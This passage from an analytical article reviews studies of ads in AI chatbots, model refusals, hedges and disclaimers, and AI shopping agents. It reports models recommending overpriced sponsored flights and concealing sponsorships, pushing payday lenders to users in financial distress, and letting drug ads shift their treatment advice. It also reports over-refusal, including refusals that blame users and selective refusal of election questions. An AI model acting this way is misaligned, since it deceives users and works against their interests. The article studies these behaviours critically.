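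OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the chat and, if the user allows personalised ads, to past chats. It says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that the ad system has its own language model, which infers what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction. The ad system therefore uses the conversation, but the ads aren't supposed to influence the chat model.

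Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI follows that rule. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 1,536 answers to product questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. Suppose Plan A comes first in 30% of answers before its owner starts advertising and in 35% afterwards. An auditor would need about 1,400 answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and still wouldn't know whether the ads or a model update had caused it. OpenAI could find out by withholding advertisers' campaigns at random and comparing the answers.

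The same audit found that ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. An ad below a ChatGPT recommendation therefore often follows what sounds like a personal opinion. If the ad and the answer name different plans, the user sees a competing option just as they are about to decide.

The boundary between ads and answers may also become less clear. In January, OpenAI described ads that users could ask questions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. In September, it began testing business-sponsored agents with selected American advertisers. A model that answers for an advertiser needs information about the product, and a promise about ChatGPT's own answers doesn't clearly cover what that agent writes.

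Other companies differ on whether to show ads in their AI products. Google puts ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but had kept them out of the Gemini app as of January 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT*. Microsoft has run ads in its Copilot assistant since 2023, and the search engine Perplexity began testing them in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*. Anthropic keeps its assistant, Claude, free of ads and mocked the idea of ads in chatbots in a February 2026 Super Bowl commercial. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Claude's ad-free status will be temporary.

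### Who sees the ads

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published the first detailed audit of ChatGPT's ads in August 2026. They set up 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up, and held more than 127,000 conversations through them. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, all clearly separate from the answers. That is under three ads per hundred conversations, far below SE Ranking's figure of one in four, presumably because many of the audit's prompts had little to do with shopping.

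Accounts from poorer areas received more ads. The odds of getting an ad fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. If the trend holds over a wide range, an account from a $100,000 area has about 0.36 times the odds of one from a $50,000 area (0.98⁵⁰). An ad rate of 4% in the poorer area would then correspond to about 1.5% in the richer one. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but they warn that their sample was too small to settle the question.

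The cause is unknown. Advertisers may have targeted certain places, the auction may assign some users a different value, or the simulated people may have chatted about different things. Income also varied only between accounts, so the income comparison rests on just 91 accounts, however many conversations each one held. In October, three of the researchers wrote again about who sees ads, in an article for the Brookings Institution (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*).

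### When the model reads an ad

Mahmud Omar, Girish Nadkarni and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested how a drug ad in the input affects a model's treatment advice (*The Lancet Digital Health*, November 2026). Doctors wrote 33 clinical cases, each with a choice of treatments. The researchers gave each case to 12 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes alone and sometimes straight after a real, clearly labelled drug ad, keeping everything else the same (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*).

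Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it, a steering effect of 12.6 percentage points. With this many responses, the overall gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect may vary widely between cases. In four of the 33 cases, models went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it. If all 12 models had done so, those four cases would account for 4/33 × 100 = 12.1 of the 12.6 points. The complete reversals probably happened in only some of the models, but the effect could still be concentrated in a minority of cases.

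The ads often shifted recommendations among treatments that were all clinically appropriate. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. Similarly, position in a list matters most when the options are close. A patient who gets one suitable drug instead of another may lose little, although the advertised one could cost more. The researchers didn't measure costs, prescriptions or patients' health.

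A doctor reading such an answer would have little reason to suspect that an ad influenced it, since the recommendation is medically sound. Only 29.9% of a subset of free-text answers mentioned the ad, though the models repeated its claims more often.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the ad influenced the model. An ad names the drug, lists its uses and praises it, and naming a drug just before the question might alone make a model more likely to pick it. A third group of responses, in which the model read a neutral paragraph about the same drug, would separate the effect of mentioning the drug from the effect of promoting it.

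The result also doesn't describe ChatGPT as OpenAI says it works, with ads kept out of answers and away from conversations about personal health. It applies more directly to a system that puts ads into the prompt, or to an assistant that reads a web page with ads on it. In the second case, the assistant's operator may have received no payment.

### When the operator asks the model to favour a sponsor

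Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. They told each model that the company earned commission from certain airlines and encouraged it, without ordering it, to prioritise their flights. When a user asked for help, the model had to choose between two comparable flights, of which the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a model's bias toward particular brands couldn't explain the result.

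Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. A second experiment tested whether models brought up a sponsored flight when the user had already chosen one on an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The table gives the results for five models. The last three columns are averages over the types of user and reasoning settings in the paper's tables, and the last two count only answers that brought up the sponsored flight.

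| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Described it more favourably | Didn't disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 96% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 71% | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 74% | 2% | 98% |

Some of these figures are uncertain because the paper's text and tables don't match. For example, the text gives rates of 28% and 50% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the second experiment, while the table gives 56% to 90%.

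The model that promoted sponsors least was also the one that most often failed to disclose the sponsorship when it mentioned one. Grok promoted the sponsor nearly every time but usually disclosed the sponsorship, so the models can't be ranked on a single scale of honesty. Wu and colleagues detected no false claims about prices, flight times or stopovers.

Wu and colleagues also looked at how models trade the user's interests against the company's. They varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000, and fitted the formula

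log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ × *r* × *c*ₛ,

where *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. A large β means that the model holds back when the extra cost is a big part of what the user owns, and a large γ means that it promotes the sponsor more as the commission rises. If the flights cost $1,300 and $600, the price term is −0.0035β for the richest user and −1.75β for the poorest. With β = 1 and even odds to start from, the poorest user's chance of hearing about the expensive flight first would drop from 50% to 15%, while the richest user's would hardly change.

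Most models responded to the user's wealth but less consistently to the commission, so they weren't simply maximising the company's income. They mostly followed the request to promote the sponsor and made exceptions for people who looked poor. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose details suggested a privileged background and to 49% of the others, even though rich travellers have no more reason to want to lose $700 just because they can better afford it.

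Wu and colleagues dispute the objection that these models only did what the operator asked, as a salesperson would. They worded the instruction as a suggestion, so declining it wasn't disobedience, and they argue that the rates therefore measure each model's own default. The operator who writes the instruction still carries most of the responsibility, but an operator who wants to protect users can't rely on an instruction alone. When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most moved in that direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases over 90% of the time.

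In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. In another test from the original paper, a user in financial distress asked for help while the sponsors were payday lenders. The open-weight models named such a lender or a payday loan in 958 of 1,000 answers, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

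The lender count came from a search for company names and loan terms, so it includes answers that named a lender to warn against it. Maier and colleagues checked 30 answers and put the overcount below 2%, but that sample is too small to support the estimate. Even if none of the 30 was wrongly counted, the true overcount could be as high as 10%. The rate would still be very high after correcting for that.

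The researchers' failed first attempts are also a reason for caution about the disclosure figures. They used a language model to judge whether each answer hid the sponsorship, and at first it found concealment in only 3% of cases because it had read the word "sponsoring" in the assistant's private reasoning, which users never see. Once the researchers removed that text, the concealment rate for open-weight models was 72%.

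In the flight test, when users asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. A table puts $1,300 next to $600, which makes the expensive flight hard to recommend. With phone plans, the drawback of the sponsored option may be its coverage, which a table without a coverage column would hide. Users also have to suspect a slant or be in the habit of asking for tables to protect themselves this way.

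### What readers notice

None of these flight experiments involved human readers, but *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), a study by University of Michigan researchers, did. Its 179 participants used a chatbot for everyday tasks, such as planning a weekend away. Some used a version without ads. For others, the chatbot included personalised product ads in its answers, labelled in one version and unlabelled in another. Participants didn't know beforehand that their chatbot carried ads, and they struggled to detect them.

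The *Ads that Talk Back* presentation reports that people found a GPT-4o chatbot more helpful with ads than without. Ads from the weaker GPT-3.5 were clumsier, and one participant called that chatbot "more of a salesperson". The ads may have raised GPT-4o's ratings because an answer that names a particular hotel or jacket feels more useful than a general one, even if an advertiser paid for the mention. The groups were small. If the researchers split participants evenly across two models and three versions, each group had about 30 people, too few to measure anything but large differences.

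The helpfulness ratings came from people who mostly didn't know about the ads. Once the researchers disclosed them, participants described ads inside answers as manipulative and intrusive. An operator that relies on satisfaction scores would therefore see no problem until users found out.

### Disclosure rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, on a point that matters to their decision. Leaving something out can be as deceptive as a false claim. In 2020, the FTC acted against LendEDU, a website that presented its rankings of financial products as objective while selling places in them. An assistant that put Plan A first for a fee and presented the list as impartial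 advice would be doing much the same. Wu and colleagues think the undisclosed sponsorships in their tests could count as deceptive if a company deployed such a system.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits, in all circumstances, giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher rank. The rule covers results for an "online search query", and it isn't obvious that a conversation with an assistant about phone plans counts as one. A broader rule in the same directive forbids traders from hiding the commercial intent of a message if this is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. This test is close to the idea of a steering effect, though courts apply it to a hypothetical average consumer rather than comparing two groups of real consumers as an experiment would.

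Two newer EU laws offer only limited help. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark ads, name the advertiser and explain why a user is seeing them. But it defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which fits a social network better than a private chat. The AI Act bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only when this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, a threshold that an overpriced phone contract would be unlikely to meet.

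Both legal systems deal best with ads beside the answer, which a label can identify, and with paid places in a ranking. Cases where a model happens to read an ad are much harder for them, because the advertiser placed an ordinary, labelled ad, the operator may not have been paid, and no one intended the recommendation to change. The Mount Sinai team recommends that developers test their systems with and without promotional text, disclose when a model receives such text, and keep it separate from clinical advice.

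### Why a label can miss the slant

A "Sponsored" label marks one option, but the slant may lie in how the answer treats the others. In the earlier comparison of phone plans, Plan A beat Plan B by 8.0 to 7.0 on price and data but lost once coverage counted too. Suppose the answer leaves out coverage and marks Plan A as sponsored, and a careful user takes half a point off Plan A because of the label. Plan A still wins by 7.5 to 7.0, and the user can't tell from the label that coverage was left out.

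A caveat about Plan B's app works the same way, because no label appears next to it. This may partly explain why labels barely reduced persuasion in the Princeton ebook experiment.

Enforcement is also difficult when every sentence about the two flights is true, because a regulator has to argue that the answer as a whole misled people. That requires showing what a fair answer would have contained, and there may be several fair answers. An operator can help by keeping a record of its instructions to the model, since an instruction to prioritise a sponsor is much clearer evidence than the wording of any single answer.

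### The case for advertising

The main argument for ads is that they pay for free access. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presents them as a way to offer powerful AI to people who don't pay for an expensive plan. Estimates from early 2025 put subscribers at about 5% of users. DT Next's *AI advertising* argues that a small paying group can't cover everyone else's costs indefinitely, and points out that television, search engines and many news sites have long relied on ads. It adds that ads based on a user's current question need less tracking across other websites than ordinary online ads, and that an ad can be convenient when someone is looking for the advertised product.

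Users seem to accept ads in exchange for free access, at least when researchers ask them. Of 409 users in Forrester's poll, 83% said they would keep using free versions with ads, and 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. In the experiments in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), free users preferred an ad-funded model, while paying users preferred their subscription. Both results concern visible, labelled ads, so they don't show that users would accept a sponsor's influence on the answer.

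So far, ads have paid for only a small part of free access. Revenue of $1 billion a year, divided by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, is about 83 cents per person, though many of them see no ads. If 5% of users pay $20 a month, subscriptions bring in about $12 a year per user. The argument that ads fund free access therefore depends mostly on what advertising could earn later, which is also what worries critics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024 (The New Republic, *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way*), and less than two years later his company was selling ads. Forrester's analysts see little reason to trust that the rule about answers will last longer than his reluctance did.

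The need to fund free access is a much better reason for a labelled ad below the answer than for a sponsored recommendation inside it. A user who ignores the ad still gets the same advice as a subscriber. If sponsors' payments influenced the answer, people on the free plan would get worse advice than those who can afford $20 a month, on the questions where a wrong purchase costs them most.

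## Refusals, hedges, disclaimers and silence

An operator that wants its assistant to favour nobody, or wants to avoid blame for bad advice, can have it decline a question, answer only part of it, hedge or add a disclaimer. Users still learn something from each of these responses, which may change what they choose.

### What people read into an omission

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much information as the occasion calls for. When a speaker gives less, listeners look for a reason. In Grice's example, a professor writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job. The letter praises only the student's English and his regular attendance at tutorials, so the reader concludes that he is no good at philosophy.

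The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a stronger conclusion about sellers in separate 1981 papers, showing that silence can reveal bad news completely. Suppose each phone company knows its coverage score, from 1 to 5, and all five scores are equally common. A company can publish its score or keep quiet, but it can't lie. If every company kept quiet, buyers would assume the average of 3, so companies with a 4 or 5 would publish. Buyers would then expect a silent company to have a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so companies with a 3 would publish too. The remaining scores, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so companies with a 2 would also publish. In the end only companies with a 1 keep quiet, so buyers can infer their score from their silence.

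The argument assumes that buyers know the company has the information and that they reason correctly about its silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this reasoning in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the omissions unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately, so they had good reason to withhold bad news. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence implies.

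Grice's idea and the economists' argument can lead to opposite readings of the same gap. Someone who sees the source as a seller should treat a missing coverage figure as a bad sign, while someone who sees it as a cooperative adviser will treat a missing warning as a good sign, because such an adviser would mention any problem it knew of. People who ask an assistant for advice probably lean towards the second reading. Neither reading is safe, since the assistant may not have found the figure.

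### Outright refusal

Suppose someone asks whether a cold remedy is safe with their blood pressure tablets, and the assistant declines to answer. What they should conclude depends on when it declines. Say they began with a 20% estimate that the combination is dangerous. If the assistant refuses 90% of questions about dangerous combinations and 10% of questions about safe ones, then

P(dangerous | refusal) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

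If the assistant refuses every question about medicines, a user who thinks a remedy has a 20% chance of being harmful should keep that estimate after a refusal. Users seldom know which questions the assistant refuses, so the same refusal may frighten one person off a harmless remedy and have no effect on another.

In some models, a refusal can also reflect ignorance. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to refuse factual questions more often when a correct answer was harder to produce. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite never refused, so an answer from either doesn't indicate that the model knows the subject.

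The reason given for a refusal directs the user's attention to danger, illegality or their own bad conduct. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests and sorted the refusals by reason. About 70% cited harm, illegality or impropriety, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% cited inability. A moral objection blames the person who asked. Even for requests about suicide and self-harm, around 40% of refusals presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Apologies appeared in over 90% of refusals from OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0–4% by early 2026. The study measured only the text of refusals, so its results don't show how many users feel ashamed or how they respond.

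People like refusals less than wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans rate responses to 18 general questions. Half of the answers were false, and some participants also saw two refusals while others saw four. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. A bare refusal scored about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the score to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four.

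Refusals didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate, although people might be expected to trust a source more once it admits that it can't answer everything. In this experiment they were right not to, because the refusals were unrelated to what the system knew. The study can't show whether users would trust a model more if its refusals depended on what it knew.

People who strongly dislike uncertainty rated the refusing systems worse and were worse at telling true answers from false ones. If they turn to another source after a refusal, they may be more likely to accept a wrong answer there. A source that will answer isn't hard to find, because models differ in what they refuse. In tests by Li and colleagues, the share of harmful requests that models at least partly fulfilled ranged from 8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38% for one version of Qwen3 32B.

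If five assistants each independently refuse a question 80% of the time, someone who tries all five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one answer, which will tend to come from a less cautious model. These studies didn't track whether users try other assistants after a refusal. If they don't, refusals favor whatever they were already doing.

### Partial answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested five styles of response on 480 people. Each participant read questions, imagined a given harmless or harmful motive for asking them, and rated prepared responses. Participants rated full answers highest, even when the motive was harmful. Flat refusals lowered ratings the most. Partial answers, which gave general information without specifics and never mentioned that anything was missing, lowered them less than half as much.

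The most popular way of holding back therefore hides the omission. Users who get a refusal know that they need another source, but those who get a vague, friendly answer about ways to stop smoking may think they have heard all there is to know. That would favor the products the answer named over those it left out. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to use the system again, but didn't record whether they noticed the omission.

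The results suggest that openly withholding information lowers a response's score. Responses that declined to give specifics and then offered related information scored above flat refusals but below partial answers. These responses also changed the subject slightly, so the lower score may not come from the admission alone.

### Hedges

A hedged answer gives the user a reason to doubt it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

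| Phrase before the answer | Share relying on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, unlike the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The weakest phrases also combine two hedges, "not sure" and "maybe", so the table can't show the effect of either one alone.

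In a 2024 experiment cited by Nahar and colleagues, Sunnie Kim and colleagues also found that first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's confidence in a model and their reliance on it. Hedges are useful if the model uses them when it is more likely to be wrong, but people can still rely on hedged answers too little. If those answers are right 60% of the time and a user has no better source, relying on only 4% of them means rejecting many correct answers.

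A hedge also prompts users to check, more openly than a partial answer does. But in a list of phone plans, a hedge about one plan's coverage mostly helps the other plans. Like caveats, hedges will tend to be attached to plans from lesser-known companies.

### Safety disclaimers

A disclaimer can signal danger or only a company's legal caution. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 patient questions. It counted answers that said explicitly that the model is not a medical professional or that its answer can't replace professional advice.

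| Year of the models | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The fall is large, but the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count sentences that only advise seeing a doctor, though this advice may send more people to one than a disclaimer does. They queried the models directly, so their count excludes any standing notice on an app's page. The tests ended in April 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

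Their other main figure, a fall to 1.05% for medical images, doesn't fit the results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging these results with those of the other three models from 2025 gives about 10%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo attached disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety. A user who saw a disclaimer on one topic and none on the other could easily conclude that the advice about medicines was more reliable. When a disclaimer appears, it favours waiting or seeing a doctor over following the assistant's suggestion. Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether patients respond that way.

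Much of a label's meaning comes from other items not having it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles, labelled as written by a person or by AI. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed that some profiles were written by people and others by AI.

### Warnings on some options only

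When some items carry a warning, people may assume that the others are sound. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. For one group, six of the 12 false headlines carried a tag saying that fact-checkers disputed them. The tags lowered the average rating of those headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised that of the untagged headlines by 0.011. Of the participants asked about untagged headlines, 21.5% thought that someone had checked and verified them.

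The second study used a larger label, the word "FALSE" across the picture, on 12 of 16 false headlines. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content, said whether they would consider sharing each headline.

| Headlines | No labels | "FALSE" on most false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False and labelled | 29.8% | 16.1% |
| False but unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True and unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% |

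This response isn't irrational. If a headline has probability *p* of being true and fact-checkers catch a share *c* of the false ones, then

P(true | no label) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

Participants had been told that fact-checkers had looked at 75% of the headlines (*c* = 75%) and that unlabelled ones were either true or unchecked. If half of all the headlines were true (*p* = 50%), an unlabelled one was 80% likely to be true. A large rise in trust in unlabelled headlines would therefore have been reasonable, though it would also have made people more likely to believe the false ones that went unchecked.

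Overall, the warnings still reduced the average sharing rate for all 16 false headlines, from 29.8% to about 21%. But if the effects on labelled and unlabelled headlines stayed the same size, warnings would increase the sharing of false headlines whenever fewer than about a third of them carried a label. In practice, the effect on unlabelled headlines should shrink as labels become rarer, because people who know that checks are rare have less reason to take a missing label as a sign that a headline is true.

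The same reasoning applies to an assistant that lists three sleeping aids and warns that one of them interacts with antidepressants. Suppose each has a 20% chance of a serious interaction, and the user believes that the assistant catches three in four. The user should then put the risk of a product without a warning at 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6%. If the assistant catches only one in four, the risk is 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16%. The products without warnings look safer because the user assumes a check that the assistant may not have made. Caveats about rivals, the strategy most closely associated with success in the Princeton ebook experiment, could also help a favoured product in this way.

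When Pennycook and colleagues also labelled most of the true headlines "TRUE", the unlabelled ones lost their advantage, and people became slightly less likely to share them than with no labels at all. An assistant could likewise state for each sleeping aid whether it found an interaction, found none or didn't check.

Warnings might also provoke reactance, the urge to resist when people feel their freedom is being restricted. A 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that a correction strengthened a false belief among strong conservatives, but later studies failed to find similar effects. Pennycook and colleagues found that the "FALSE" label cut sharing more for headlines that suited a participant's politics (17 points) than for the others (11 points). But a headline is easy to give up, so the result may not carry over to a person who badly wants a particular medicine.

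### Election questions and the neutral refusal

Companies have good reason to make assistants refuse questions about elections, since a slanted or false answer could influence votes. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Gemini answered only 2% of election prompts. ChatGPT answered most of them but made mistakes, such as stating that voting in European elections is not compulsory in any EU member state. The paper argues for blocking election prompts strictly and consistently.

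*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares models on a broader range of political requests, including requests to argue one side of an issue. It reports how often the models refused, how often they volunteered opposing views and how even-handed they were.

| Model | Refused | Volunteered opposing views | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 37% | 90% |
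| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 42% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 27% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 37% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 30% | 53% |

The two tests used different prompts, so they don't show that Gemini has become more willing to answer. In the table, refusing more often isn't associated with being more even-handed. Grok refused most and scored worst on even-handedness, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever refused and scored about as well as Gemini.

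Refusing to discuss two candidates can change how people vote, even though it adds nothing in favour of either. A refusal is therefore not neutral even in the sense of leaving voters where they would have been without asking, whether or not that is the right baseline. Without the assistant, some voters would have looked elsewhere. Suppose 60 in 100 would have read about both candidates, but only 45 do so after a refusal, because the other 15 give up or decide that the topic is off limits. If reading about both raises a little-known candidate's support from 20% to 40%, the refusal moves 15 × 0.2 = 3 votes in every 100 from that candidate to the better-known rival.

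Refusal comes closest to neutral when the assistant declines all questions of a given type, explains that rule and points to a good source. Selective refusal is worse. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that, in tests on the 2024 American election, the older model Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer some polling questions about Kamala Harris but answered them about Donald Trump. A user who asked those questions about both would have had figures for only one candidate.

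A refusal may still be better than the answer it replaces. Nahar and colleagues cite a study in which an AI persona invented answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted the invented answers more than half the time. An assistant that often gets election rules wrong should probably send people to the electoral authority.

That argument is about accuracy. Even-handedness doesn't seem to require refusals, since the consistency training in the 2026 paper raised one model's even-handedness from 82% to 98% while its refusals fell from 4% to zero.

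## When an AI agent chooses and buys for the user

In a delegated choice, an AI agent, a language model that can operate websites and payment systems, chooses for the user and carries out the choice. Someone who tells an agent to "get me a better phone plan for under £15" may hear nothing more until the new SIM card arrives. Researchers measure steering as before, except that they present the options to the agent in two different ways and compare what it picks.

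### What the user hands over

| Step | What the agent does | Judgement the user no longer makes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Turns the request into criteria | What "better" means, and how much each criterion counts |
| Search | Picks a shop and a search term | Where to look and when to stop |
| Shortlist | Keeps a few of the results | Which options deserve a closer look |
| Selection | Settles on one | Whether the best of them is good enough, or whether to wait |
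| Payment | Places the order | Whether the product is worth the money after all |

A user who follows an assistant's recommendation has already given up much of the first three steps. A user who delegates the purchase also gives up the last two, and loses the chance to learn while shopping. People who browse for a stapler find out what staplers cost, and may notice that some can staple thirty sheets and others only ten, a difference they hadn't thought to ask about.

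### What shopping agents can do now

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users buy from Etsy and Shopify merchants without leaving the chat, and Perplexity added one-click checkout to its search answers for paying users in the United States. Envisioning's *All challenges*, a tracker of technology trends, records both launches but notes that the direct checkout model has since shifted, so neither is a safe guide to what the products will do next year. Smarter Sorting, a vendor, compared five assistants in *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* and described a checkout for ChatGPT and Perplexity but not for Gemini, Copilot or Claude. Amazon reports that 250 million customers have used its own shopping assistant, Rufus, according to Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*.

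With one-click checkout, a person still has to click to buy. Fuller delegation is easier to find in experiments. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what negotiating style. Each volunteer's answers became the instructions for their own agent. The agents struck deals with each other in Slack channels, and the volunteers then exchanged the goods.

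### A simulated shop with eight products

The most detailed study of what such agents buy is *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by researchers at Columbia, Yale and the company MyCustomAI. They built a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). Its page shows eight real products from one category, such as staplers, toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. A model gets a screenshot of the page and a general request, and picks one product.

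For each trial, the researchers shuffled the positions at random and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly added tags to some products: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and a warning of low stock. They then fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score,

U = β₁ × position + β₂ × tags + β₃ × ln(price) + β₄ × ln(reviews) + β₅ × rating + θ + ε,

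where θ is the product's fixed appeal and ε is random noise. If V is the score without the noise, the chance that the model picks product *j* is

P(*j*) = e^V(*j*) / Σ e^V(*k*),

where the sum runs over all eight products. Adding an amount β to a product's score multiplies its odds by e^β. Claude Sonnet 4 had a coefficient of 1.224 for the top row, and e^1.224 is about 3.4, so being in the top row multiplied a product's odds by 3.4. If two otherwise equal products sat one above the other, the upper one would get 3.4 / (3.4 + 1) = 77% of the choices between them.

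The table shows how each change affects a product that a model would otherwise pick 10% of the time, and how far the seller could raise the price without the agent buying it less often.

| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance of being picked, from 10%* | | | |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
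| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| *Price rise that would cancel the gain* | | | |
| Top row instead of second | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | about a third | 67% | about a quarter |

The shop's own endorsement had a very large effect on which product the models chose, although none of them could check the basis for it. Low-stock warnings had little effect or slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen.

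All three models picked products more often from the top row, but the best position in that row varied by model. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was the two middle columns. Moving a product there from the bottom right corner, where Claude picked it 4.5% of the time, made Claude pick it about five times as often. Moving it to the top left corner produced only half that increase. When the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, the best position was first for Claude and GPT-4.1 but third for Gemini. A shop therefore has no single position that works best with all three models, whether it wants to promote its best product or sell the placement.

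Most of the position effect remained when the models were told to ignore position. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" tag, but some position bias remained.

### Model updates and rewritten descriptions

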